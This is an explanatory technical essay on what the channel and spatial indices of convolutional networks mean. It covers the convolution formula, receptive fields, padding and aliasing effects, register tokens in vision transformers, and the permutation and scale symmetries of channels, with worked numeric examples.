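# What the channel index of a convolutional network means

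## What is the channel index, and how does it differ from the spatial indices?

A convolutional neural network is a neural network used mainly on images. It takes the pixels of a picture and computes a series of arrays of numbers, called layers, each from the one before. The last layer holds the answer, such as a score for each type of object that the picture might show. The numbers that determine how one layer is computed from the previous one are called weights. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a large set of labelled images. Researchers applied convolutional networks to character recognition in the 1990s. The networks came into wide use after *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights trained to sort 1.3 million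 photographs into 1000 classes.

All convolutional layers use the same format as a colour image. Each pixel of the image has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the image is an array with three indices, two for position and one for colour. The array is written $x(u,k)$, where the spatial index $u=(u_1,u_2)$ gives the position and the channel index $k$ gives the colour, here 1, 2 or 3. For a given image, a single value $x(u,k)$ is called an activation, and all the activations with the same $k$ form a two-dimensional map called a channel.

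After the input, the data is still a grid of positions with a set of channels, but the channels no longer represent colours. AlexNet's first layer, for example, has 55 by 55 positions and 96 channels, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. Each channel comes from one filter, a small block of learned weights that the network applies at every position. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that channels are also called feature maps. Some course notes call a layer's channels its "depth", which can be confusing because depth also means the number of layers.

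In the computer's memory, the three indices differ only in step size. Another textbook, *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), describes how a common software library stores a 32 × 32 × 3 array as a single line of numbers. A step of one in the channel index moves one place along the line, a step in one spatial index moves three places, and a step in the other moves 96. Any other difference between $u$ and $k$ has to come from what the network does with the array.

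### The convolution formula

Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, writes the step from layer $j-1$ to layer $j$ as a sum of convolutions followed by a simple function $\rho$:

$$x_j(u,k') = \rho\Big(\sum_{k}\sum_{u'} x_{j-1}(u',k)\; w_{j,k'}(u-u',k)\Big)$$

Here $x_{j-1}(u',k)$ is the activation at position $u'$ in channel $k$ of the earlier layer, and $u$ and $k'$ are the position and channel of the new activation. The filter for the new channel $k'$ is $w_{j,k'}$, which has one weight for each combination of an offset $u-u'$ and an input channel $k$. (Mallat writes $v$ and $k_j$ for $u'$ and $k'$.)

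The sum over $u'$ covers only a small window around $u$, because the filter is zero outside it. Mallat puts the usual width below 10. To compute all of channel $k'$, the network slides the same filter across the grid and repeats the calculation at each position. The sum over $k$ covers every channel of the earlier layer, so each new activation depends on all the channels at the few positions inside the window.

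The last step applies $\rho$, a pointwise non-linearity, which is a function that acts on each number separately. The usual choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, $\rho(\alpha)=\max(\alpha,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear step. Most networks also add a constant to each sum before applying $\rho$, but Mallat's formula omits it.

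*Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter in the online edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has an example small enough to check by hand. The input has two channels of 3 × 3 activations. The rows of the first channel are 0, 1, 2; 3, 4, 5; and 6, 7, 8. Each number in the second channel is larger by one. The filter's window is 2 × 2, so it has four weights for each input channel, or eight in total. The calculation for the top-left output value is as follows, with each window read row by row.

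| Input channel | Activations in the window | Weights | Products | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 6, 12 | 19 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 12, 20 | 37 |

The output is 19 + 37 = 56, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The next layer receives only this sum, and other inputs with quite different contributions from the two channels could produce the same total.

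Moving the window one step to the right gives 72, and the two positions in the row below give 104 and 120. The four values make up the new channel. The textbook then creates a second filter by adding one to every weight. Applied to the same input, this filter produces a second channel, whose top-left value is 76.

The example pairs the top-left weight with the top-left activation, whereas the term $u-u'$ in the formula rotates the filter by 180 degrees first. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that the two operations are interchangeable when the network learns its filters, because training can equally well produce the rotated filter.

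Many networks also contain pooling steps, which shrink the grid. Pooling slides a window over the positions and replaces the activations inside it with one number, usually their maximum or their average. Max pooling over the four values above would leave 120. Pooling works on each channel separately, so it merges neighbouring positions but not channels.

### Neighbours in space and neighbours in number

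The formula treats the spatial and channel indices differently only in the arguments of the weight, $w_{j,k'}(u-u',k)$. Position enters as the difference $u-u'$, so the weight depends on the distance and direction between two positions, and the same weights apply everywhere. The channel index $k$ enters directly, so the weight depends on which channel it is.

Convolution assumes that nearby positions are related, and this suits images because pixels that lie close together usually belong to the same edge or surface. Dumoulin and Visin therefore class width and height as axes "for which ordering matters". *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) contrasts convolutional networks with learning methods that ignore the order of their variables. Those methods would learn the same thing if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, but a convolutional network would do much worse because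 its windows would hold pixels from all over the picture. The older practice of unrolling a 32 × 32 colour image into a list of 3072 numbers also discards the spatial arrangement, and Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Lecture 5*, give this as the reason for turning to convolution.

Convolution also assumes that the statistics of natural images are much the same in every part of the frame, so that a filter that is useful in one corner is useful in the others. The UNC Charlotte slides show how much this reduces the number of parameters. AlexNet's first layer has 290,400 activations, each computed from a window of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, using 363 weights and a constant. If every activation had its own set, the layer would need more than 100 million parameters. With one set per channel, it needs 96 × 364, or about 35,000. The reduction comes entirely from sharing weights across positions,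 since the 96 filters share none with one another.

The formula has no such structure along the channel index. It contains no difference $k'-k$, and no term that links channel 5 more closely to channel 6 than to channel 90. Within a filter, each input channel has its own weights, which training sets without regard to the channel's number. The sum over $k$ is also the same in any order. If the second input channel in the worked example were stored first, along with its weights, the sum would be 37 + 19 instead of 19 + 37, and the total would still be 56.

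*Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs* (2021) looked at the last convolutional layer of a trained image classifier and found, for each channel separately, the images closest to a given image. Channels 5 and 13 had three of these neighbours in common. Channel 10, whose number lies between theirs, shared none with either, and it picked out images from non-vehicle classes with very different features. Three channels and one query image are weak evidence by themselves, but the formula also gives no reason to expect channels with close numbers to be similar.

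Some networks restrict the sum over $k$ to reduce computation. According to the textbook, a 5 × 5 convolution with 128 input and 128 output channels on a 256 × 256 image takes over 53 billion operations. Designs such as ResNeXt therefore split the channels into blocks and compute each new channel by summing over only one block. In such a network, the value of $k$ indicates only which block a channel is in, and the channels within each block are still unordered.

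Because every filter weights and adds channels, a property of the image need not have its own channel. A weighted combination of channels is called a direction. In a colour image, the average of red, green and blue is a direction that measures brightness, and red minus green is a different direction. A single channel is the special case in which only one weight is non-zero. Before the non-linearity, a filter with a one-pixel window only computes such a combination at each position. The textbook warns against expecting one channel to be "the" edge detector, since training makes the channels useful jointly, and a direction that combines several channels may detect edges instead.

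### Labels at the two ends

The channel index $k$ has a well-known meaning at both the input and the output of a classifier. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, course notes from TU Delft (2023) describe an input of 32 × 32 × 3 and an output of 1 × 1 × 10. At the output, the spatial grid has shrunk to a single point and the channel index runs over the classes. One value of $k$ indexes the score for "bird", and another the score for "car". AlexNet's output has 1000 such entries.

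At the input and output, the meaning of the channel index comes from outside the network. The camera and the file format determine which input channel is red, and the people who labelled the training images chose which output number means "bird". No one assigns meanings to the channels in the layers between. Training adjusts the filters to reduce the error of the final answer, so channel 40 of the third layer can stand for anything that the later layers can use.

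Channels can also have known meanings without having a meaningful order. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are listed in an arbitrary order, so the fourth class isn't "between" the third and the fifth in any meaningful sense. The red, green and blue channels could also be put in any order if the first layer's weights were reordered to match.

Inner channels can still have a meaning if the design provides one. Mallat describes a simpler network in which each new channel comes from just one earlier channel, with no sum over $k$. The channel index then records the filters applied so far, $k_j=(k_{j-1},h)$, where $h$ is the latest one. If those filters are copies of one small wave pattern rotated through evenly spaced angles, $h$ stands for an orientation, and neighbouring values of $h$ stand for neighbouring orientations. The channel index of an ordinary network lacks this structure because the filters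 are learned freely and the channels are added together at every layer. Mallat lets channels combine because the simpler network loses information that many classification tasks need.

### The problem as stated in 2017

Jacobsen, Oyallon and colleagues (2017) state the difficulty compactly in *Multiscale Hierarchical Convolutional Networks*. They use $v$ for the channel index, which is $k$ in the formula above. They write that it is hard to understand what $v$ means because its size and properties change with depth, and because it "mixes multiple unknown signal attributes with an arbitrary ordering". An attribute is a property of the image that can vary, such as orientation, colour or type of object. Their remark contains four claims, which are easier to judge separately.

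The number of channels changes from layer to layer. AlexNet's convolutional layers widen from 96 channels to 384, and those of LeNet, a 1990s network, widen from 6 to 16, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. The spatial grid changes size too, but a position in a coarse grid still corresponds to a region of the finer one, whereas channel 300 of a wide layer has no counterpart in a layer with 96 channels.

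What the channels represent also changes from layer to layer, even when the layers have equal width. Channel 40 of one layer and channel 40 of the next share only their number, because the later one is computed from all the channels of the previous layer. According to Jacobsen and colleagues, the variations that distinguish one class from another are at first spread over positions and move into the channel index layer by layer, until at the output the spatial index $u$ has disappeared and only the class is left.

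A channel may also mix attributes, so that one value of $k$ stands for several at once. The sum over $k$ makes this possible but not inevitable, because training could in principle set most of a filter's weights to zero and keep the attributes separate. The attributes are "unknown" in that nobody chose them, so there is no list to check a channel against.

The order of the channels is arbitrary. It would be arbitrary even if every channel had a single, clear meaning and a name, just as the order of the ten output classes is.

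Two of the four claims need no experiment, since the network's design specifies the number of channels and the formula shows that their order is arbitrary. The other two, what the channels contain and how badly they mix it, depend on training, and only measurements on trained networks can settle them. Jacobsen and colleagues offer no such measurements for ordinary networks. They say that channels mix their contents in a short review of the standard architecture, before proposing a network that replaces the single channel index with several ordered ones.

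## Do the spatial indices really keep their meaning?

Jacobsen and colleagues find the channel index hard to understand but do not raise the same doubt about the spatial index $u$. The usual view is that a position in a deep layer still stands for a region of the image. Part of this view follows from the convolution formula, but the rest depends on stride, padding and training, and experiments have found several exceptions.

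### Translation equivariance

Let $T_g$ shift an array by $g$ positions and leave its channels as they are, so that $T_g x(u,k)=x(u-g,k)$. Let $\Phi_j$ stand for the whole computation from the image to layer $j$. If the network doesn't subsample and the image has no edges, then

$$\Phi_j(T_g x) = T_g\,\Phi_j(x)$$

Shifting the image and then computing the layer gives the same array as computing the layer and then shifting the output. This property is translation equivariance, which both Mallat and Jacobsen et al. call covariance.

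When the picture moves by $g$, an activation moves from $u$ to $u+g$ but stays in channel $k$, because the filter weights depend on positions only through the difference $u-u'$. The window around $u+g$ now contains the numbers that the window around $u$ contained before, and the network multiplies them by the same weights. The pointwise non-linearity preserves this match, and the same argument applies at every layer.

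Most networks also subsample, which means that some layers compute an output only at every second position, or every $s$-th. The number $s$ is the layer's stride. If the strides up to layer $j$ multiply to $S$, the equation becomes

$$\Phi_j(T_{Sg}\,x) = T_g\,\Phi_j(x)$$

for whole-number shifts $g$. Moving the image by $S$ pixels moves the layer by one position, and for shifts that are not multiples of $S$ the equation guarantees nothing. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, calls this weaker property periodic shift-equivariance. Every step with stride 2 doubles $S$, so a network with five such steps has $S=32$.

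### From a deep position back to the pixels

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. In a stack of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1, an activation in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels. An activation in the second layer depends on 3 × 3 first-layer activations, whose overlapping receptive fields together cover 5 × 5 pixels. An activation in the third layer depends on 7 × 7 pixels.

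*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a study of medical image reconstruction, gives a general rule that it takes from Araujo and colleagues. If $m_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $s_l$ is the stride, then a patch of width $r_l$ in layer $l$ depends on a patch of the previous layer with width

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (m_l - s_l)$$

The calculation starts from a single activation, with $r=1$, and works backwards. For three 3 × 3 layers with stride 1, it gives 1, 3, 5, 7, as above. If the first layer has stride 2, the last step becomes $2\cdot 5+(3-2)=11$, so a single subsampling step widens the receptive field from 7 × 7 to 11 × 11 pixels. The centres of neighbouring receptive fields are now two pixels apart instead of one, so the address is also coarser.

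### Heat maps and global pooling

Class activation mapping is a method for showing which parts of a picture raised a classifier's score for a given class. It suits networks that end in global average pooling, which replaces each channel of the last convolutional layer with its average over all $N$ positions. A weighted sum of these averages then gives the score of class $c$. Leaving out a constant,

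$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u x(u,k)$$

where $w_{ck}$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Global pooling removes $u$ altogether. The network passes on one number per channel, and from those numbers alone nobody could tell whether the bird was on the left or the right.

The position is still available one step earlier, and exchanging the two sums recovers it:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u M_c(u), \qquad M_c(u) = \sum_k w_{ck}\,x(u,k)$$

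$M_c(u)$ is the contribution of position $u$ to the score. These values form a small grid, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph and overlays in colour to make a heat map. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and a total stride of 32, the grid has only 7 × 7 values, so the smooth patches of colour come from the enlargement.

The heat map keeps the position $u$ and sums over the channels $k$, so renumbering the channels along with their weights would not change it. The sum also discards what each channel contributed, so a user can see where the evidence for the class lies but has to guess what it consists of. Suppose that the weights for "bird" are 1 for channel 1 and 2 for channel 2. A position with activations 4 and 0 and a position with activations 0 and 2 both receive the value 4. If channel 1 responds to feathers and channel 2 to twigs, the bird and the branch under it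 are equally hot on the map.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the idea to networks with other final layers. It weights channel $k$ by the derivative of the class score with respect to $x(u,k)$, averaged over all positions. Like the earlier method, it sums the weighted channels over $k$, and it then sets negative values in the map to zero. In the network above, the derivative is $w_{ck}/N$ at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the same map except for its scale and the negative values set to zero.

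Both methods assume that the activations at position $u$ depend mainly on the part of the image that corresponds to $u$. Receptive-field arithmetic gives only the outer limit of that part. In many deep networks this limit is wider than the whole image, so a heat map could not locate anything if every pixel within the limit affected the activations equally.

### The centre of the receptive field counts most

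The pixels in a receptive field don't contribute equally to the output. With three 3 × 3 layers of stride 1, the receptive field is seven pixels wide, and the numbers of routes from those pixels to the output along one axis are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. Multiplying the counts for the two axes gives 49 routes for the central pixel and one for each corner pixel.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what happens as the stack grows. They measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output activation with respect to that pixel, and used the term effective receptive field for the pixels whose influence is not negligible. For $n$ layers of width $m$ with equal weights and stride 1, the influence along each axis approaches a Gaussian bell curve with standard deviation

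$$\sqrt{\frac{n(m^2-1)}{12}}$$

The effective width thus grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical width grows in proportion to it. Quadrupling the number of layers makes the theoretical field about four times as wide but the effective field only twice as wide. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) reaches the same square-root law by treating each layer as a step in which a pixel's influence diffuses outwards.

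The proofs rest on simplifying assumptions, such as weights with the same statistics in every layer, so measurements on trained networks are better evidence. Luo and colleagues trained a network with four subsampling steps to label every part of street scenes. Its top layer had a theoretical receptive field of 505 × 505 pixels. The effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and nearly 150 afterwards, when it covered roughly 7% of the theoretical area. In a second network, trained on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, the theoretical field was 74 × 74, more than twice the width of the image, but the effective field didn't fill the image.

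This mostly helps the spatial index keep its meaning. A position in a deep layer corresponds to a smaller region of the input than the one calculated from the filter widths and strides, and Luo and colleagues conclude that much local information survives many layers of convolution. Because the region grows during training, its size also depends partly on what the network learns.

### Zero padding gives away the absolute position

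A filter window at the edge of the grid extends beyond it. Most networks fill the missing places with zeros, which keeps the output grid as large as the input grid. This zero padding breaks equivariance near the border, because a pattern there is next to zeros where the same pattern in the middle would be next to image content. Each further layer carries the difference another step inwards.

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested how much a network's activations reveal about absolute position. They froze the weights of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small readout module to turn the activations into a ramp that rises steadily from the left edge of the image to the right. The module had a single 3 × 3 filter and no padding of its own. The ramp is the same for every image, so the readout can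 only succeed if the activations differ from place to place in a consistent way. The researchers scored the readout by its rank correlation with the true ramp, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

| Input to the readout | Photographs | Plain white images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 activations | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-152 activations | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A white image is the same everywhere, so under exact equivariance all positions of a layer would have identical activations and no readout could tell them apart. The position information found in white images must therefore come from the edges. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, its score on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. When they gave the readout alone a frame of zeros, its score rose from 0.01 to 0.27, and to 0.40 with a frame twice as thick. VGG16's weights had been trained with padding,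 so removing it may have disturbed more than the position information. Other sources of position information could also account for the remaining 0.38.

Absolute position information increases with depth. The first block of VGG16 gave a score of 0.10 and the fifth 0.66. The fifth block has more channels to read from than the first, but it also scored higher than the fourth (0.61), which has the same number of channels. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), a follow-up study, also found more absolute position information in deeper layers.

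Networks seem to use the position information that padding provides. VGG16 with padding, trained from scratch to outline objects, reached an average overlap of 23.1% with the correct regions, against 12.3% for the same network without padding.

The index $u$ still points to the same region, but the activations at $u$ also contain some information about $u$ itself. Islam and colleagues also tried a readout with a 1 × 1 filter, which can only combine the channels at a single position, and it still reached 0.54 with VGG16. The channels therefore mix absolute position with other attributes, and the two kinds of index are less separate than the notation $x(u,k)$ suggests.

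### Subsampling and one-pixel shifts

Subsampling causes a more serious problem. Zhang illustrates it with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling with a window of two and a stride of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place, with the last number wrapped round to the front, gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Shifting it by two places gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the original output moved by one position, as the equation with stride requires. A shift of one place is not a multiple of the stride, and it changes the output into a different pattern.

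In signal processing, this effect is called aliasing, and it occurs when samples are too far apart to capture the finest detail in a signal. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, describe a channel that responds only when, for example, an eye is exactly in the centre of its window. With a stride of two, the channel responds to an eye on an even pixel but misses one on an odd pixel. A one-pixel shift can therefore change the channel's average over all positions, so global pooling no longer makes the output independent of the shift. In InceptionResNetV2, a deep classifier with a total subsampling factor of 60, exact equivariance holds for only one in 3600 shifts.

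Azulay and Weiss ran six trained networks on 1000 photographs and changed each photograph by one pixel. In the worst case, the network's top prediction changed almost 30% of the time, but those photographs had been shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a black background, unlike the training images. When they shifted an ordinary crop by one pixel, the top predictions of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 changed between 5% and 14% of the time. They also trained classifiers on the activations of intermediate layers. The predictions of classifiers that used early layers changed less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

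Zhang's remedy is to blur each channel slightly before subsampling. In the example with eight numbers, blurring changes the two outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifted images classified two shifted copies of an image the same way 88.1% of the time. The strongest blur raised this to 98.1% and increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. For ResNet50 on the much larger ImageNet collection, agreement rose by only 2.1 percentage points.

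Larger models and training sets have not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two vision models trained on very large image collections. For each test image, they searched 1300 others of the same class for the one with the most similar representation, then checked whether shifting the crop by one pixel changed the closest match. A random shift changed it for 18% of images with OpenCLIP and 15% with DINOv2. When an adversary could choose the one-pixel shift, these figures rose to 43% and 38%. DINOv2's class label changed for only 2.4% of random shifts.

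Some designs have exact guarantees, but only for cyclic shifts, where pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that choosing the sampling positions according to the image (adaptive sampling) gives perfect consistency under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, and that anti-aliasing extends consistency to fractions of a pixel. When a real camera turns, however, new scenery enters the frame. Shifman and Weiss found that a network built to withstand cyclic shifts still failed on about one image in ten under the worst realistic one-pixel shift.

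These experiments measure the final output or a summary of the whole image, so a changed result doesn't show that position $u$ has begun to describe another region. The feature maps that Azulay and Weiss print suggest that the output changes because responses disappear. In the last layers of two modern networks, a channel responds to an object at one location but not at all after a small shift. A heat map built on such a layer can lose an object or show it too faintly, but is much less likely to put it on the wrong side of the picture.

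### Tokens that stop describing their own patch

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, pose the most direct challenge to the meaning of the spatial index. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. The patch's position in the grid takes the role of $u$, and each number's position in the list takes the role of $k$. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each token information from all the others, not just those in a small window, so after one layer a token can contain information from anywhere in the image.

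Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some tokens lose information about their patch. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens had a norm (the token's length as a vector) above 150, while most had a norm below 100. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, mainly on patches that resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. A linear classifier correctly identified the grid position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. The outliers also gave less accurate reconstructions of their patch's pixels.

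The outlier tokens contained information about the whole image. A classifier given one randomly chosen ordinary token per image recognised types of aircraft with 17.1% accuracy, compared with 79.1% when given one outlier token per image. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model learns to recognise patches that hold little of interest and reuses their tokens to store global information.

To test this idea, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The outliers disappeared from the image grid. On one standard set of photographs, a method that locates objects from the tokens improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later traced the outliers to particular neurons and moved them to an extra token by editing those neurons' activations, without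 retraining.

The effect appears in some models but not others. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the position test, defining outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model. In the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's accuracy was 45.5% for ordinary tokens and 7.6% for outliers, a wider gap than before. In two smaller models from other families, the gap nearly vanished (7.5% and 7.1% in DeiT3-M) or reversed (6.8% and 8.2% in OpenCLIP-B). In the text, they nevertheless count both models as confirming the pattern, which fits the models' pixel reconstruction results better than these percentages. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid in stages as convolutional networks do, the classifier identified the position of every outlier correctly.

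This kind of reuse is harder in a convolutional network because information from distant pixels has to pass through many small windows, and the measurements of Luo and colleagues show that little of it usually arrives. The transformer results show that a grid of positions is not enough to keep the contents local. In a convolutional network, the contents stay local in large part because the windows are small.

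### An address without a counterpart

The spatial index in a convolutional layer is best understood as an address in the input image. The filter widths and strides determine which pixels can affect position $u$, whatever the weights are. Padding and aliasing change the values at $u$, sometimes badly, but not which pixels can affect it. The index becomes coarser with each subsampling step, and global pooling removes it, leaving only the channel index.

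No similar calculation exists for the channel index, because a channel's number does not affect what its filter responds to. Jacobsen and colleagues' contrast therefore holds for convolutional networks up to the pooling step, as long as "meaning" refers to where the information comes from. How the activations at $u$ relate to that region is learned in training, so neither the position index nor the channel index determines it.

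## Why can the channels be put in any order without changing the network?

A convolution sums over its input channels, and the total is the same in any order. Reordering the channels of an inner layer therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, as long as the weights that produce those channels and the weights that multiply them in the next layer are reordered in the same way. This property is called permutation symmetry.

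### Reordering two consecutive layers

Take two convolutional layers, and let $b_k$ be the constant, or bias, that the earlier layer adds in channel $k$:

$$x_1(u,k)=\rho\Big(b_k+\sum_{i}\sum_{u'} x_0(u',i)\,w_{1,k}(u-u',i)\Big)$$

$$z_2(u,k')=\sum_{k}\sum_{u'} x_1(u',k)\,w_{2,k'}(u-u',k)$$

Here $x_0$ is the input, whose channels have the index $i$, and $z_2$ is the later layer's sum before its own bias and non-linearity. A permutation $\pi$ gives each channel $k$ of the earlier layer a new number $\pi(k)$, and no two channels get the same number. The weights of the reordered network, marked with a tilde, are

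$$\tilde w_{1,\pi(k)}=w_{1,k},\qquad \tilde b_{\pi(k)}=b_k,\qquad \tilde w_{2,k'}(\cdot,\pi(k))=w_{2,k'}(\cdot,k)$$

The filter and bias that used to produce channel $k$ now produce channel $\pi(k)$. Since $\rho$ is the same function in every channel, $\tilde x_1(u,\pi(k))=x_1(u,k)$. In the later layer, each filter has one slice of weights per input channel, and the slice for channel $k$ has moved to place $\pi(k)$ as well. Every activation therefore meets the same weights as before:

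$$\tilde z_2(u,k')=\sum_k\sum_{u'}\tilde x_1(u',\pi(k))\,\tilde w_{2,k'}(u-u',\pi(k))=z_2(u,k')$$

The two networks add up the same products in a different order, so their outputs agree for every possible image. (On a computer the last digits can differ, because rounding depends on the order of addition.)

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the same argument with matrices. At each offset in the window, a layer's weights form a matrix with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. Reordering the channels between two layers multiplies the earlier layer's matrices on the left by a permutation matrix $P$ and the later layer's on the right by $P^\top$. The two cancel because the activation function satisfies $\rho(Pz)=P\rho(z)$ and $P^\top P$ is the identity.

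In software, a layer's weights form an array indexed by output channel, input channel, height and width (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space*). Reordering the channels means reordering the earlier layer's array along its output index and the later layer's array along its input index.

Many networks also apply batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU. It replaces the sum $z$ in channel $k$ with

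$$\gamma_k\,\frac{z-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All four numbers with the index $k$ have to move with the filter. Pooling needs no adjustment, because it works on each channel separately.

### Two channels swapped

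Suppose the earlier layer is the one in the small textbook example, where one filter produced the values 56, 72, 104 and 120. Its second filter produces 76, 100, 148 and 172. The later layer has one 2 × 2 filter, with weights 1, 0, 0, 1 for channel 1 and 0, 1, −1, 0 for channel 2. The table compares this network with two altered versions.

| Version | Channel 1 | Its weights | Sum | Channel 2 | Its weights | Sum | Total |
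|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56, 72, 104, 120 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 176 | 76, 100, 148, 172 | 0, 1, −1, 0 | −48 | 128 |
| Both layers reordered | 76, 100, 148, 172 | 0, 1, −1, 0 | −48 | 56, 72, 104, 120 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 176 | 128 |
| Only the earlier layer reordered | 76, 100, 148, 172 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 248 | 56, 72, 104, 120 | 0, 1, −1, 0 | −32 | 216 |

The total stays at 128 when both layers are reordered together. If only the earlier layer is reordered, the activations are multiplied by the wrong weights and the total becomes 216, so swapping two channels in a trained network without reordering the next layer's weights to match damages the network.

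A layer with 64 channels has 64 choices for the first place, 63 for the second, and so on, so there are 64!, or about $1.3\times10^{89}$, possible orders. For 128 channels, Deng and colleagues give $3.86\times10^{215}$. In a plain stack of layers, the order in each layer can be chosen independently, so the number of orders for the whole network is the product of the numbers for each layer.

The number of possible orders is enormous, but the order accounts for little of what a layer stores. Recording one order of 64 channels takes 296 bits. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,928 weights and biases, which take more than a million bits at the usual 32 bits each. Similarly, Deng and colleagues estimate how many distinguishable functions a network can compute, and find that removing the duplicates due to symmetry changes the estimate only slightly in wide networks.

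### The scale of a channel is arbitrary too

ReLU networks have another exact symmetry. For any positive number $\lambda$, $\rho(\lambda\alpha)=\lambda\rho(\alpha)$. Multiplying a channel's filter and bias by $\lambda$ therefore multiplies all its activations by $\lambda$, and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by $\lambda$ cancels the change. In the example, a filter ten times as large turns 56, 72, 104 and 120 into 560, 720, 1040 and 1200. With the weights 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 in the later layer, the sum is still 176. Each channel can have its own $\lambda$, which applies at every position. If batch normalisation follows the convolution, $\lambda$ multiplies $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ instead of the filter and bias. The size of the filter then hardly matters, because the normalisation divides it out.

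So an activation of 560 in one channel and 76 in another is not evidence that the image contains more of one attribute than of the other. The two numbers are in different units, and the units can change without affecting the output. The size of the filters can also change without affecting the output, so a rule that shrinks a network by deleting the channels with the smallest filters could delete different channels from two networks that compute the same function.

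Comparisons within one channel remain valid after rescaling. Rescaling multiplies all of a channel's activations by the same positive factor, so the images that activate it most strongly keep their ranking, and zeros stay zero. The product of an activation and the weight that multiplies it in the next layer stays the same. Class activation maps consist of such products, so they do not depend on the channels' scales.

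Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, examine what this means for a common way of studying a layer. Researchers multiply two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and add up the products. Doing this for every pair of inputs gives a table of similarities. Reordering the neurons leaves the table unchanged, but making one neuron's activations ten times as large makes its contribution to every entry in the table a hundred times as large. Theiss and colleagues took small networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), added neurons with no effect on the output, duplicated neurons and rescaled them. The resulting networks had exactly the same function, but their similarity tables were almost uncorrelated.

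Training can make the scales less arbitrary. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training procedures include, tends to balance a channel's incoming and outgoing weights. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, each feature's strength reflects its contribution to the output in the version of a network with the smallest weights. Strengths may be roughly comparable in a network trained this way, but this depends on the training rule, since the function the network computes does not set a common scale.

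### Where the architecture restricts the order

Residual networks have fewer possible orders than plain stacks. They consist of blocks with a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output, channel by channel. The block that Deng and colleagues analyse computes

$$\phi(h)=h+\rho\big(K^{(2)}\star\rho(K^{(1)}\star h+b^{(1)})+b^{(2)}\big)$$

where $h$ is the input and $K\star h$ stands for a convolution with the filters $K$. The channels between the two convolutions can take any order, as in a plain stack. The output channels cannot, because the addition pairs channel 17 of the output with channel 17 of the input. If only one of the two changed its order, the block would add unrelated channels together. The input and output of a block must therefore share one order, and since the output is the next block's input, the same order applies through the whole series of blocks, called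 a stage.

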